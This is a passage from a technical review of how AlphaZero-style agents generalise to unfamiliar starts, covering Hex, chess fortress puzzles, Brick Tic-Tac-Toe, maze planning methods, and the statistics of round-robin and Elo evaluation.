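*Experiments with Hex in OpenSpiel and AlphaZero* (Daliri, 2022) came closer to testing unfamiliar starts. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons with a chain of stones. Daliri's AlphaZero agents did reasonably well against standard opponents but sometimes made poor moves in uncommon positions. The suspected reason was that an agent playing itself soon settles on good moves, so it gets little practice at answering bad ones.

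To fix this, Daliri forced the opening of each practice game. The program picked at random from a list of every sequence of one, two or three legal moves, including bad ones, and the agent played on from the resulting position. There are 44,136 such sequences on a 6×6 board and 254,080 on an 8×8 board.

Daliri tested the agents on 200 positions on the smaller board and 500 on the larger one, using a solver to work out the winning moves in advance. An agent chose one move in each position and scored a point if that move was winning. The table shows each agent's best score at any stage of training, first with Black to move and then with White.

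| Forced openings in training | 6×6 board | 8×8 board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 89% | 48.4% / 52.0% |
| One move | 96% / 99% | 72.8% / 75.6% |
| Two moves | 96% / 95% | 54.8% / 60.8% |
| Three moves | 100% / 100% | 72.0% / 74.4% |
| One, two or three moves | 99% / 100% | 70.8% / 70.8% |

The averages over the second half of training were also higher with forced openings, by about 8 to 27 percentage points on the 8×8 board. These averages are a useful check because best scores can overstate the strength of an agent whose results fluctuate, as these did.

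Daliri presents this as faster learning, since all the agents had the same short training. The results are also some evidence about play in unusual positions, because the test positions came from games that began with a random move. But an agent trained with forced openings had practised such beginnings, so the test mostly rewarded it for covering more of the game and didn't require it to cope with a kind of start that its training had left out. Finding one winning move is also easier than winning the whole game from an unfamiliar position.

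The number of openings mattered little. On the 8×8 board, the agent trained on the 64 possible first moves did about as well as the agent trained on 249,984 three-move openings. The agent trained on 4,032 two-move openings did worse than both. There was only one agent of each kind, so that could be chance, and Daliri did not conclude that any combination was best.

Kim, Lee and Hwang, in *Generalized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Othello under Dynamic Board Constraints*, trained one Othello agent on 6×6 boards, 8×8 boards and 8×8 boards with four blocked squares. It won 75–81% of its games against four simple rule-based opponents. Kim and colleagues call this generalisation, but the test boards appear to be the same three kinds the agent trained on. The result does show that a single small network can learn several layouts at once.

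### When varied starts didn't transfer

The main counter-evidence comes from chess puzzles. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) collects 53 positions that chess programs tend to misjudge. Many are fortresses, in which the weaker side can draw because the stronger side cannot break through. In one, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, White draws by moving the king between white squares and loses with any other move. After normal training, the paper's AlphaZero agent solved only 3.64% of the set, even with a million simulations per position.

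Zahavy and colleagues then started half of the agent's practice games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, and the other half from the normal start. With this training, the agent solved 96.23% of the set, so self-play could teach it these positions once it practised them.

In two further experiments, the agent trained on 36 of the 53 puzzles and was tested on the other 17, which it had not practised.

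| How they chose the 17 test puzzles | Solved |
|---|---|
| At random, so that variations of many test puzzles were in the training set | 15 of 17 (88.24%) |
| The original Penrose position and all its variations, with none of them in the training set | 2 of 17 (11.76%) |

The agent had 36 extra starting positions both times, so the difference in results came from how closely those positions resembled the test puzzles. It did very well when it had practised on puzzles similar to the ones in the test. When the whole family of test puzzles was missing from its training, it solved only 2 of 17 (about 12%), not far above the 3.64% it managed across the full set with no puzzle training.

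Training on 36 chess puzzles helped transfer much less than adding a single brick position did in Brick Tic-Tac-Toe. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the argument, that an agent will learn general play if it gets enough different starts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people had chosen the puzzles specifically because they fool chess programs. The 36 training puzzles were also largely variations on one another, so they contained fewer than 36 separate ideas.

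The two tests also require different skills. When the brick moves, the agent still wins by building and blocking lines of four, only with a different square out of play. Learning why one fortress is a draw may not help the agent evaluate another correctly, because each depends on its own arrangement of pieces.

Zahavy and colleagues also found that practice from a new start helps more when the games reach an informative result. In a second set of puzzles, which required long sequences of correct moves, the agent solved 76.47% after practicing only from each puzzle's first position. Adding starts from partway through the solutions raised this to 88.23%, and choosing early moves more randomly raised it to 94.11%. In the fortress set, they varied the starting value of the counter for the rule that makes a game a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Games that began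 with a high count ended in a draw much sooner, and the agent then solved all 53 puzzles. The agent had trained on these puzzles, so the changes improved its learning, but the results don't test whether it could transfer that learning to new positions.

### What kind of variety helps

The results make more sense if the important factor is which features of the game change between starting positions, not how many positions there are. Adding one board with the brick at D3 brought the centre into play, which no number of extra positions with the brick at D4 could have done.

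The same idea helps explain the chess result. The random split gave the agent examples from every family of puzzles, while the other split removed one family completely. More variations on the remaining families would probably have done little to make up for the missing one. In Hex, 64 first moves may have been enough because they already led to the main kinds of position the agent had been neglecting.

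If this is right, varied starts protect an agent mainly against the kinds of change its designers thought to include. Tan and Motani knew the brick would move, so they could move it in training. An agent trained on many brick positions might still fail on a board with two bricks, because having a single brick would have been as constant in its training as D4 was for the fixed-start agent.

Another possible explanation for D3's success is that it is close to the test square. D3, D4 and E5 are all in the central nine squares, and an agent might cope well only with bricks near those it has seen. The 88.8% win rate on unseen boards is evidence against a strict version of this explanation, since most of those boards had the brick further out. But those boards may have been easier, because a brick near the edge blocks fewer lines, and one in a corner blocks only 3 of the 88.

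Training an agent with the brick at D4 or in the corner at A1 would help separate the explanations. The corner games would leave open the centre and, with their mirror images, all 13 lines that matter on the test board, but the corner brick would be far from E5. If the benefit comes from practice with an open centre, this agent should also beat Minimax on the test board. If the agent needs practice with bricks near the test square, it should do much worse than the agent trained on D3 and D4.

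## The case that better search can correct a misled network

Another approach keeps the fixed-start agent's network and changes how the search uses it, instead of first improving the network with varied practice games. On this view, a moved brick makes some of the network's outputs wrong, but the agent loses only if the search gives those outputs too much weight or runs out of simulations before it finds the errors.

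Running ten times as many simulations raised the fixed-start agent's win rate across all 49 brick squares from 28.4% to 74.3%, but the agent still lost all 100 games on the test board, which had the brick at E5. If search can correct the network on many boards, something must have prevented it from doing so on this one.

### How a fixed brick can mislead the network

Tan and Motani did not examine the network's outputs on the test board, so the explanation here is an inference from the network's design and training.

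The brick grid in the network's input was the same in every training example, so training never taught the network what the grid meant. The first layer applies its pattern detectors to 4×4 patches of the board, so the brick always affected the same 16 of that layer's 49 positions, and the later layers always received the same signal from it.

An input that never varies during training can still affect a network's outputs. The weights attached to the brick grid could have settled at any values that worked with the brick at D4. When the brick moves to E5, the usual signal disappears from around D4 and a similar one appears around E5, where the later layers have never received it. That could disturb the outputs slightly or badly.

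The prior for D4 is another likely source of error. D4 was never a legal move in training, so its prior on the test board is either close to zero or untrained, in which case it could have almost any value.

Training normally protects reasonable moves from very low priors, but D4 had no such protection. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which studies a chess network, explains that PUCT spreads its visits over every move with a non-negligible prior and value, and that the network learns to copy this spread.

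### How a low prior can hide a good move

Suppose a good move has a very low prior probability, P, and the search has not yet tried it. Another move has nearly all the prior probability, has received every simulation so far, and has an average value of 0.3. The exploration constant is 1, as in Brick Tic-Tac-Toe.

After N simulations, the untried move's score is just its bonus, P√N, because its average value starts at 0. The rival's score is 0.3 plus its own bonus, which is about 1/√N by then. The search tries the good move only when

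P√N > 0.3 + 1/√N, or equivalently P > 0.3/√N + 1/N

The right-hand side is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04 with 100 simulations and about 0.0095 + 0.001 = 0.0105 with 1,000. The search therefore never tries a move whose prior is below about 4% with 100 simulations, or below about 1% with 1,000.

| Prior of the good move | Simulations before the search first tries it |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 70 |
| 2% | About 320 |
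| 1% | About 1,100 |
| 0.1% | About 92,000 |
| 0.01% | About 9 million |

Once a move's prior is very low, cutting it to a tenth means the search needs nearly a hundred times as many simulations before it first tries the move. If training pushed D4's prior close to zero, going from 100 to 1,000 simulations would not change whether the agent considered playing there.

The search can leave a move untried even when the prior is ordinary. With 48 legal opening moves, an equal prior would give each about 2.1%. If the first move tried had an average value of 0.3, the search would need about 210 simulations before it tried another.

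Overconfidence makes the problem worse. The fixed-start agent probably won most of its practice games as first player by the end of training, so its value estimates for the first player may have been close to 1. If the rival's average were 0.9 instead of 0.3, the thresholds would rise to about 10% and 3%. If the rival's average fell below zero, the search would soon try other moves, however low their priors, because it counts an untried move as 0.

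When the network rates the first player as winning, every reply that the search has tried scores badly for the second player, perhaps −0.9 on average. Untried replies count as 0, which is better, so the search tries them all fairly quickly, including D4. A low prior could therefore stop the agent from considering D4 for itself, but probably not for its opponent. If the agent overlooked its opponent's threats through D4, a wrong value estimate is the more likely cause.

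These figures depend on the program's settings. Czech, Korus and Kersting (2021), in *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search*, count an untried move as a loss, with a value of −1, which would raise the thresholds in the example above to about 14% and 4%. Their program also uses an exploration constant of 2.5, which would lower them to about 6% and 2%.

During training, random noise in the prior sometimes makes the search explore moves it would otherwise neglect. Tan and Motani switched the noise off for their tests, which is normal practice. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela Chess Zero also adds no noise in play, and among moves with few visits its search favours those with a high prior.

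### How a wrong value estimate misleads the search

Even if the search tries a good move, it may reject the move because the network misjudges the positions that follow. Trudeau and Bowling point out that AlphaZero's search improves on the prior only if the value estimates are accurate enough.

Suppose a winning move has a fairly high prior of 20%, but the network values the positions after it at −0.2 for the player who made it. The rival move still averages 0.3. The search first tries the winning move after about eight simulations, then returns to it only when its bonus has grown enough to make up for the poor average. The winning move gets 3 visits out of 100, or about 12 out of 1,000. Ten times as much search therefore reduces its share from 3% to about 1%, and the agent doesn't choose it because it plays the move with the most visits.

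More simulations correct this kind of error only if they reach positions that the network evaluates accurately, or the end of the game, where the search uses the true result. Even then, averaging slows the correction. If ten simulations through a move return 0.6 each and an eleventh finds a loss, scored as −1, the move's average drops only to about 0.45. Later simulations will follow the opponent's winning reply more often and lower the average further, but the agent may have to move before that happens.

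Early in a game of Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, the search rarely gets that far. Even if it considered only one move for itself at each turn, the opponent would have 47 possible replies to the first move and 45 to the next, which makes 2,115 lines of play four moves deep. A search of 1,000 simulations would cover fewer than half of them.

Some value errors are fairly harmless. If the moved brick raised the first player's estimated chances by the same amount in every position, the search would explore less but still rank the moves correctly. The damaging errors make a worse move look better, for example if the network counts a row that needs E5 or misses a threat through D4.

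Priors and value estimates can go wrong separately, even though one network produces both. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) shows this in ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe, which is small enough to work out the true result of every position. AlphaZero soon learned to play the game well, but its value estimate predicted a loss in some winning positions, sometimes very confidently. In many of these positions, the prior still favoured the winning move.

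Search can also make an agent play worse. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021) reports that adding tree search to an already trained agent lowered its performance. The search looked at situations that the agent had rarely met in training, where its value estimates were poor. The proposed correction tries to separate moves that are better from those whose apparent advantage could be noise. An AlphaZero-style agent is less exposed to this problem on its training board because its search chooses the moves in its practice games, but every position on the test board is new to it.

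### AlphaZero in altered mazes

Tamassia and Böhmer tested whether better search could make up for a network that was out of date after a change. Their mazes were 8×8 grids in which the agent started at the top left and had to reach the bottom right. Two horizontal walls crossed the grid, each with one gap at the left or right. The agent could move one square at a time, but not diagonally. If it hit a wall, it stayed in place without a penalty.

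The experiment used two training mazes, one with the first gap on the left and the second on the right, and the other with the sides swapped. Each agent was then tested with one or both gaps moved. An agent that reached the goal in *t* steps scored 0.95 to the power *t*, so the shortest possible route, 14 steps, scored 0.49. An agent that hadn't reached the goal after 100 steps scored 0.

For each training maze, Tamassia and Böhmer trained networks from ten random seeds and evaluated each one with ten further seeds. They compared three kinds of search using these networks:

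- Standard AlphaZero used PUCT, with both the policy prior and the value estimates.
- A version without the prior used an older rule called UCT, which explores moves according to their visit counts alone. Its score for a move is Q(s,a) + C√(log N(s) / N(s,a)), and it still relied on the network's value estimates.
- Their own method, Extra-Deep Planning, changed three parts of the search.

Dropping the prior improved results in some mazes, including both where one gap had moved from the left-then-right arrangement. But Extra-Deep Planning did far better than either alternative. The difference was greatest when both gaps had moved, reversing the route the agent had learned. Extra-Deep Planning solved both of these reversed mazes, while standard AlphaZero hardly improved in them even with a relatively large number of simulations. In the master's thesis behind the paper, *Change of Plans! Adaptive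 AlphaZero Planning Methods for Novel Test Environments*, Tamassia (2025) reports that no other agent scored above zero when trained on left-then-right and tested on right-then-left.

These failures are more likely due to the value estimates, and to how the search responded to them, than to a bad prior. The version without a prior also did badly. Tamassia and Böhmer tuned the exploration constant for both standard searches, and the best values were 0 and 0.1. At those settings, even the PUCT version gave the prior little or no weight.

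### How Extra-Deep Planning works

Extra-Deep Planning sets the exploration constant to 0, so the search always follows the moves with the best average value. With a limited number of simulations, this greedy search looks further ahead than one that explores many paths, so it detects sooner that a change in the surroundings has blocked a route. Setting the constant to 0 also removes the policy prior from the PUCT formula, so the method relies on the value estimates alone.

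It also keeps the useful part of the search tree after each step, whereas standard AlphaZero implementations usually discard the tree and start again. Tamassia's thesis shows why reusing the tree this way works particularly well with a narrow search. If every position in a tree of *N* positions has *b* branches, (*N* − 1)/*b* positions remain after one step. The agent keeps 63 of 64 positions if each has one branch, but only 21 if each has three.

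Finally, it blocks loops by removing any move that returns a search path to a square it has already visited. An agent trained with a gap on the right will head right, and if a wall now fills the gap, it will walk into the wall. It then stays on the same square, which still has a high value estimate from training. Each wasted step lowers the value of that path by only 5%, so ten of them lower it by about 40%. Standard search can use all its simulations walking into the wall, whereas loop blocking removes that move after one attempt.

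Tamassia and Böhmer took out each change in turn and tested the rest on the two reversed mazes.

| Change removed | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| Greedy search (constant set to 1 instead of 0) | Much worse with few simulations, less so with many |
| Keeping the search tree | A larger drop, which also shrank with more simulations |
| Blocking loops | Close to zero, however many simulations the agent had |

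They also examined where the search went when it built a tree of 512 positions from a square near the middle of the maze. Without loop blocking, it kept exploring towards the right-hand corner and never got past the wall. With loop blocking, it reached the goal several times and concentrated on routes that led there.

### Where deeper search worked and where it didn't

Tamassia's thesis also tested agents on grids with obstacles after training them on empty grids. In one layout, the agent had to weave around long walls and spend several steps moving in a direction that had been wrong during training. Extra-Deep Planning was almost perfect on both the 8×8 and 16×16 versions. In another layout, a narrow passage led through a wall next to a dead end. On the 16×16 version, Extra-Deep Planning did no better than the standard searches, and its results began to improve only with the largest number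 of simulations.

A different method from the thesis, Penalty-Driven Deep Planning, did solve the large narrow-passage layout. It looks for signs that the network's values are out of date. In these tasks, a correct value estimate should rise by about 5% with each step towards the goal. If the values along a path don't rise this way, the method lowers the value of the place where the problem seems to begin, which makes the search more likely to explore elsewhere. Penalty-Driven Deep Planning did less well than Extra-Deep Planning in most of the altered mazes.

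In a simulated driving task with parked cars as new obstacles, exact repeats were rare because the car could be at any position and speed. Tamassia therefore counted two very similar situations as a loop. Extra-Deep Planning again reached the goal more often than the standard searches and had fewer collisions.

The maze results are good evidence that a better search can make up for an out-of-date network without further training. They also show that extra simulations are not enough when the search keeps using them to repeat the same mistake. It is still unclear how much of this carries over to a game with an opponent.

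### Would the same changes work in Brick Tic-Tac-Toe?

Loop blocking, the change that mattered most in the reversed mazes, would do nothing in Brick Tic-Tac-Toe. Each move adds a piece and no piece ever leaves the board, so the same position can't occur twice in a game.

The maze results therefore can't be used to predict how well the other two changes would work in Brick Tic-Tac-Toe. They might still work, because the game also lacks the loops that trapped the maze agents. Chess positions can repeat, but blocking every repetition could be harmful, since a losing player may want to repeat a position to get a draw. Tamassia gives a similar warning about tasks in which returning to an earlier state is useful.

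Greedy search is also harder to use with so many legal moves. The maze search tries all four moves from a position once before it applies its selection formula, so a low prior can't prevent a first visit. Doing the same in Brick Tic-Tac-Toe would take 48 simulations for the opening position and 47 for the next, so a search of 100 simulations could do this for only two positions. If the program instead gave untried moves a value of 0 and no bonus, it would keep choosing the first move it tried as long as that move's average was positive.

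Keeping the search tree between moves would also help less in a board game than in a maze. A maze agent can keep the part of the tree it explored most because it chooses where to go next, whereas in a board game the opponent chooses the reply. If 1,000 simulations were spread evenly over 47 replies, the agent would keep only about 21 simulations after the opponent moved.

The networks were also wrong in different ways. The maze network received only the agent's coordinates, so moving a gap in the walls did not change its output for any position. Those outputs were out of date near the moved gaps but could still be roughly right elsewhere, such as close to the goal. The Brick Tic-Tac-Toe network received the brick's new location as input, and that unfamiliar input could distort its outputs for the whole board.

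Tamassia considers what would happen if a network could see the new obstacles. A network trained on various obstacle layouts might adapt to a new one, but a network trained without obstacles might give wrong priors and values everywhere, because it would have no experience of them. The fixed-start agent is closer to the second network, even though it always had a brick on the board. Search would then have fewer reliable value estimates to work from than it had in the mazes.

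Errors also do more damage when there is an opponent. A maze agent that takes a wrong turn loses a few steps and can try again, but a Brick Tic-Tac-Toe agent that misses one threat can lose the game. Greedy search is a risky way to look for threats, because the opponent may need only one good reply out of more than forty.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different fault, a mismatch between the simulator used in the search and the real world. It presents a version of MCTS for such cases and proves that the value estimate at the root converges at a rate comparable to that of standard MCTS. In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, the search has the exact rules of the test board, and only the network's outputs may be wrong.

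### Search improvements in chess and crazyhouse

Czech and colleagues changed AlphaZero's search in chess and in crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. They kept the networks fixed, so any gain came from the search. They found that PUCT often needs an impractical number of simulations to return to the best move when the first evaluations are misleading. This is the value problem described above, and it occurred even in games that the networks had trained on.

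Their remedy was to make a small share of simulations explore at random. Such a simulation follows the best known moves to a randomly chosen depth, usually a shallow one, and then tries a different move. The program doesn't pass the result back to positions higher up the tree, because it would distort their averages. In crazyhouse, with five seconds per move, random exploration added about 100 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 64% against the original. All their changes together added about 310 points in crazyhouse and 69 in chess.

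This exact method might not find D4, however. It tries unvisited moves from highest prior to lowest, so a move with a prior near zero would come last. If 1% of simulations explored this way, a search of 1,000 simulations would include only about ten, some of which would start exploring deeper in the tree. Choosing among the unvisited moves with equal probability would give D4 a better chance. Czech and colleagues also flattened the priors throughout the tree, which would help a move with a low prior but do little for one with a prior close to zero.

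They also changed the search to keep track of positions whose result it has proved, which could help with wrong value estimates. If a player has a move that wins by force, the program marks the position as a win and stops relying on the average. If every move loses, it marks the position as a loss and stops running simulations on it.

In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, this would prevent optimistic estimates from outweighing a loss that the search had already proved. But the proof can take many simulations. Once the opponent has three in a row with both ends open, the search may have to try around 40 possible defences and find the opponent's winning reply to each. Starting from that position, 100 simulations could be just enough, but they would probably not be enough several moves earlier, when the agent could still prevent the threat.

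### Telling a bad prior from a bad value estimate

In the tournament, the version of the fixed-start agent that plays the highest-prior move without search lost all 100 games as first player on the test board. If the first player can always win there, the prior must have favoured a losing move at some point. But this doesn't explain why the search failed to correct the mistake. A low prior may have kept the search from exploring a better move, or a wrong value estimate may have made the better move look bad.

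An experiment could separate the effects of the priors from those of the value estimates. The agent trained on D3 and D4 won every game on the test board with 100 simulations, and its network and the fixed-start agent's are both public. A program could take the priors from one network and the value estimates from the other, then play against Minimax on the test board with the same number of simulations.

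| Source of the priors | Source of the value estimates | Result as first player |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-start agent | Fixed-start agent | Lost all 100 games |
| Agent trained on D3 and D4 | Fixed-start agent | Unknown; wins would point to bad priors |
| Fixed-start agent | Agent trained on D3 and D4 | Unknown; wins would point to bad value estimates |
| Agent trained on D3 and D4 | Agent trained on D3 and D4 | Won all 100 games |

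If neither mixed agent won, both outputs would probably need correcting. If both won, correcting either one would be enough. The mixed agents should also play on the training board, where both original agents win. A loss there would suggest that the two networks don't work well together.

However, the agent trained on D3 and D4 might have priors good enough to win without search, so it could win even with bad value estimates. A narrower test would keep the fixed-start network and change only D4's prior, raising it to the average for the legal moves whenever D4 is free. With 1,000 simulations, the search would then usually try D4 at least once if the best alternative move had an average value of 0.3. If the agent began to win, the low prior was the main obstacle. If the search tried D4 when it was the right move and still rejected it, the value estimates were the problem.

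## What the round-robin results do and do not show

The explanations so far all start from the same two scores, 100–0 against Minimax with the brick at D4 and 0–100 with it at E5. Tan and Motani got those scores from a round-robin tournament they ran to find the agent that generalises best. A round-robin ranks players well, but testing generalisation requires more.

### What a test of generalisation needs

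In a round-robin, every player meets every other on the same board, so none gets an easier set of opponents. Each pair plays in both seats, so moving first gives no player an overall advantage. Testing generalisation means comparing the same player's results on different boards. This tournament had seven players but only two boards, and extra boards would help with that test far more than extra players would.

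| What the test needs | What Brick Tic-Tac-Toe had |
|---|---|
| Games in both seats | Of the three AlphaZero players, only AlphaZero 1000 also played second against Minimax |
| Independent games | Unclear |
| Several test positions | One in the tournament, 48 in the later test of every brick square |
| A known correct result | A sketched proof and Minimax's unbeaten record as first player |
| Each player's level as well as its drop | Scores on all 49 boards for AlphaZero, but on only two for MCTS |

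We can learn little from the games AlphaZero 1000 played as second player, because the first player can apparently force a win. Minimax, moving first, beat it in all 100 games on each board. Tan and Motani count this as further evidence that AlphaZero doesn't generalise, but those losses include every game on the board it was trained on.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) came closer to meeting these needs in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and played 1,024 games between each pair of agents, with each agent moving first in half of them. MoHex, an existing program, plays perfectly on boards of those sizes, so Jones could measure how far each agent fell short of perfect play. However, each agent trained and played on only one board size, so this did not test generalisation either.

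### Whether the hundred games were independent

If both players always choose the same move in the same position, every game will repeat the first, so a score of 0–100 is evidence of only one loss.

A winless score rules out less when it comes from fewer independent games. If an agent's true chance of winning each game is *p*, its chance of winning none of *n* independent games is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper confidence bound on *p*, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

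| Independent games, all lost | Upper bound on the true win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |

If the games were identical, the agent's win rate in that exact match is zero. The 95% bound applies more broadly, to how often the agent would win on the test board if play varied a little, for instance if Minimax replied differently.

With the search noise off for testing, the agent's play would vary mainly through its random choice of early moves, and Tan and Motani don't say whether they kept that in the tournament. AlphaZero NS always plays the move with the highest prior, so it adds no variety. Minimax plays the move with the best score, but the paper gives no rule for breaking ties. The MCTS players do vary because they judge positions by random play, and a score like 51–49 would be impossible if every game were the same.

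Repetition is a known problem with AlphaZero. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) describe the program as "approximately deterministic" when the amount of search is fixed. To get varied games, they had it choose each of the first 20 half-moves at random, with probability proportional to the number of times the search had visited that move.

In the test on all 49 brick squares, the ten games on a single board didn't always end the same way. If the tournament used the same settings, the 100 games against AlphaZero 100 were probably not all identical, but the number of independent games is unknown.

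That test also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the settings, because games on different boards can't be copies of each other. With 100 simulations, the fixed-start agent lost 351 of its 490 games. Since it played ten games per board, it lost on at least 36 boards. If rotations and mirror images count as the same board, it lost on at least six of the ten distinct boards. With 1,000 simulations, its 126 losses came from at least 13 boards. One repeated game therefore can't explain the agent's trouble with moved bricks, though it might explain the clean sweep at E5.

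All of these games used one trained network, so they can't show whether a second network, trained the same way from different random initial weights, would also fail at E5.

### The missing games

Seven players make 49 pairings of a first and a second player, including each player against a copy of itself. Tan and Motani report results for 26 of them. The 23 missing pairings include all 12 between an AlphaZero player and an MCTS player.

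The ranking is nevertheless, from best to worst, Minimax, MCTS, AlphaZero and random play. MCTS ranks above AlphaZero only because it won some games against Minimax when playing first on the test board, while AlphaZero won none. Games against the random player don't help rank the other three methods, since all three won every game against it.

Two players' results against a shared opponent can be a misleading guide to how they will do against each other. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) played the chess program Stockfish against itself at three strength settings. The middle setting won all 200 games against the lowest, and the highest scored 93.8% against the middle. Against the lowest, the highest scored 93.9% over 400 games and lost 18 of them, although the other two results might have suggested it would win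 every game.

The AlphaZero agent might have a weakness that Minimax exploits and MCTS doesn't, such as overlooking lines through D4. It might just as easily lose to MCTS too, and only the missing games would show whether it does.

### Five identical scores

Five pairings involving MCTS have exactly the same score on both boards. This would be unremarkable if the scores were 100–0, but neither player won every game in these pairings.

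The chance that two independent samples of *n* games with the same true win rate *p* contain exactly the same number of wins is roughly 1 / (2√(πnp(1 − p))). With 100 games and a win rate of 70%, np(1 − p) is 21 and the chance is about 6%.

| First player | Second player | Score on both boards | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS 1000 | MCTS 1000 | 70–30 | 6.2% |
| MCTS 10000 | MCTS 10000 | 70–30 | 6.2% |
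| MCTS 1000 | MCTS 10000 | 15–85 | 7.9% |
| MCTS 1000 | Minimax | 9–91 | 9.9% |
| MCTS 10000 | Minimax | 51–49 | 5.6% |

The chance of all five matching is the product of these figures, about 1 in 600,000. This assumes that moving the brick did not change the true win rates. If it did, five matches would be even less likely. The random player's games against itself do differ between the boards, at 60–40 and 53–47. Tan and Motani do not explain the matching scores.

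The matches affect only part of the argument. If the two columns aren't separate samples, they provide no evidence that MCTS played as well after the brick moved, because both of its results would come from a single set of games. The AlphaZero results don't depend on these pairings.

### Level and drop

MCTS isn't trained on any board, so neither D4 nor E5 is a new board for it. A change in its score between the two would reflect a difference in how hard they are for the first player. MCTS is therefore a useful control, but a steady score wouldn't show that it had learned something general.

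A steady score can also be a low one. The table gives each player's win rate as first player against Minimax.

| First player | Training board | Test board | Average of the two | All 49 boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero 100 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 28.4% |
| AlphaZero 1000 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 74.3% |
| MCTS 1000 | 9% | 9% | 9% | No result |
| MCTS 10000 | 51% | 51% | 51% | No result |
| Minimax | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

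AlphaZero 1000 dropped by 100 points from one board to the other and MCTS 10000 did not drop, yet their averages over the two boards are almost equal. AlphaZero 1000 won 74.3% of its games over all 49 boards. MCTS 10000 has no results on 47 of those boards and would need to win about 75% of its games on them to match that overall rate.

A brick near the edge blocks fewer lines, which may make the first player's task easier. AlphaZero 1000 also took nearly three times as long per move. In the same time, MCTS could have run about 29,000 simulations, which would probably have raised its score. With equal simulations, AlphaZero did much better, since MCTS 1000 won only 9% on the boards it played.

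The tournament makes the claim that MCTS generalises better than AlphaZero look much stronger than it is. MCTS 10000 did better at E5, but there is no evidence that it does better across brick positions in general, and the available figures tend to favour AlphaZero.

The original finding about AlphaZero doesn't need MCTS at all, because it compares one network's results against the same opponent on two boards.

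The E5 result is a poor guide to the size of the problem, however. AlphaZero 1000 lost all 100 games there but won about three-quarters of its games overall, so E5 must be among its worst boards. Tan and Motani give no reason for choosing it. They may have wanted a square near the centre, but an unusually bad result tends to look less extreme when researchers test more widely. In Flick and colleagues' first study, White won 40.0% of games with the weakest of ten opening moves, against 46.9% with the other nine. In new games the gap shrank from 6.9 points to 2.6, which could easily be chance. The average over all 49 boards therefore summarises the fixed-start agent's performance better than its score at E5.

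### How Elo ratings come out of a round-robin

Tan and Motani report plain win counts, but many tournaments turn their results into Elo ratings. An Elo rating is a number for each player, chosen so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between them. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) gives the standard formula for the chance that player *i* beats player *j*:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

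Equal ratings predict 50%, and a lead of 200 points predicts 76%.

One way to find the ratings is to start all players at the same number and adjust their ratings after each match. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) does this with a starting rating of 1,000 and 100 matches per pairing. The winner of a match gains 2 × (1 − *p*) points, where *p* was its predicted chance of winning, and its opponent loses the same amount. A player gains one point for beating an equally rated opponent and about half a point for beating one rated 200 points lower. The program goes through the results repeatedly until the ratings settle.

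The other way is to fit all the ratings at once. The method in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) picks the ratings that minimise

−Σ [u log p + (1 − u) log(1 − p)]

where *u* is 1 if the first-named player won and 0 if it lost, and the sum runs over every game. According to *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), the fit settles when each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. Very different tables of results can therefore produce the same ratings. Rock, paper and scissors all get equal ratings, which predict 50% for matches that one side always wins.

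Ratings can leave out much of what happened in the Brick Tic-Tac-Toe games. On the training board, AlphaZero 1000 and Minimax each won 100 of their 200 games against each other. Those games alone would give them equal ratings, which would not show that the first player won every game. On the test board, AlphaZero 1000 won none of its 200 games against Minimax, and no finite rating gap predicts a score of zero. MCTS 10000 won 51 of its 200 games against Minimax on each board, which puts it about 186 rating points below Minimax.

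Elo ratings also have no natural zero, because adding 500 points to every player's rating changes none of the predictions. Jones set perfect play at zero, so a rating of −50 means almost perfect play on any board size. Mészáros and colleagues ran separate tournaments for standard chess, Chess960 and Horde, and the ratings in each averaged zero. If changing the starting position made every player equally worse, those ratings would stay the same. A lower rating in Chess960 than in standard chess therefore means that a player did worse relative to the other players, not necessarily that it played worse.

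Ratings also depend on which players are included. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each player, the fitted ratings predict that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to 63%, although A and C play as before. Three of the seven players in the Brick Tic-Tac-Toe tournament share one network, so ratings from it would have a similar problem.

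### Using openings to keep games different

The usual way to prevent repeated games is to start them from different openings. For standard chess, Mészáros and colleagues took openings from an encyclopaedia. For Chess960, which has no such book, they let Stockfish play the first ten moves for both sides. In *Game Arena*, a tournament between language models, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that all the models favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. They added a second contest that began from 20 popular openings, and the overall ranking stayed similar.

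An opening may favour one side, so each pair of players should play it twice, swapping seats. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) does this and gives Stockfish's assessment of each opening, which is typically about half a pawn in White's favour. The two games aren't independent, because a lopsided opening tends to produce one win for each player. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, which describes how the project tests new versions, therefore treats the pair as a single result with five possible values, from two losses to two wins. This makes the estimates more accurate, and tests need many fewer games.

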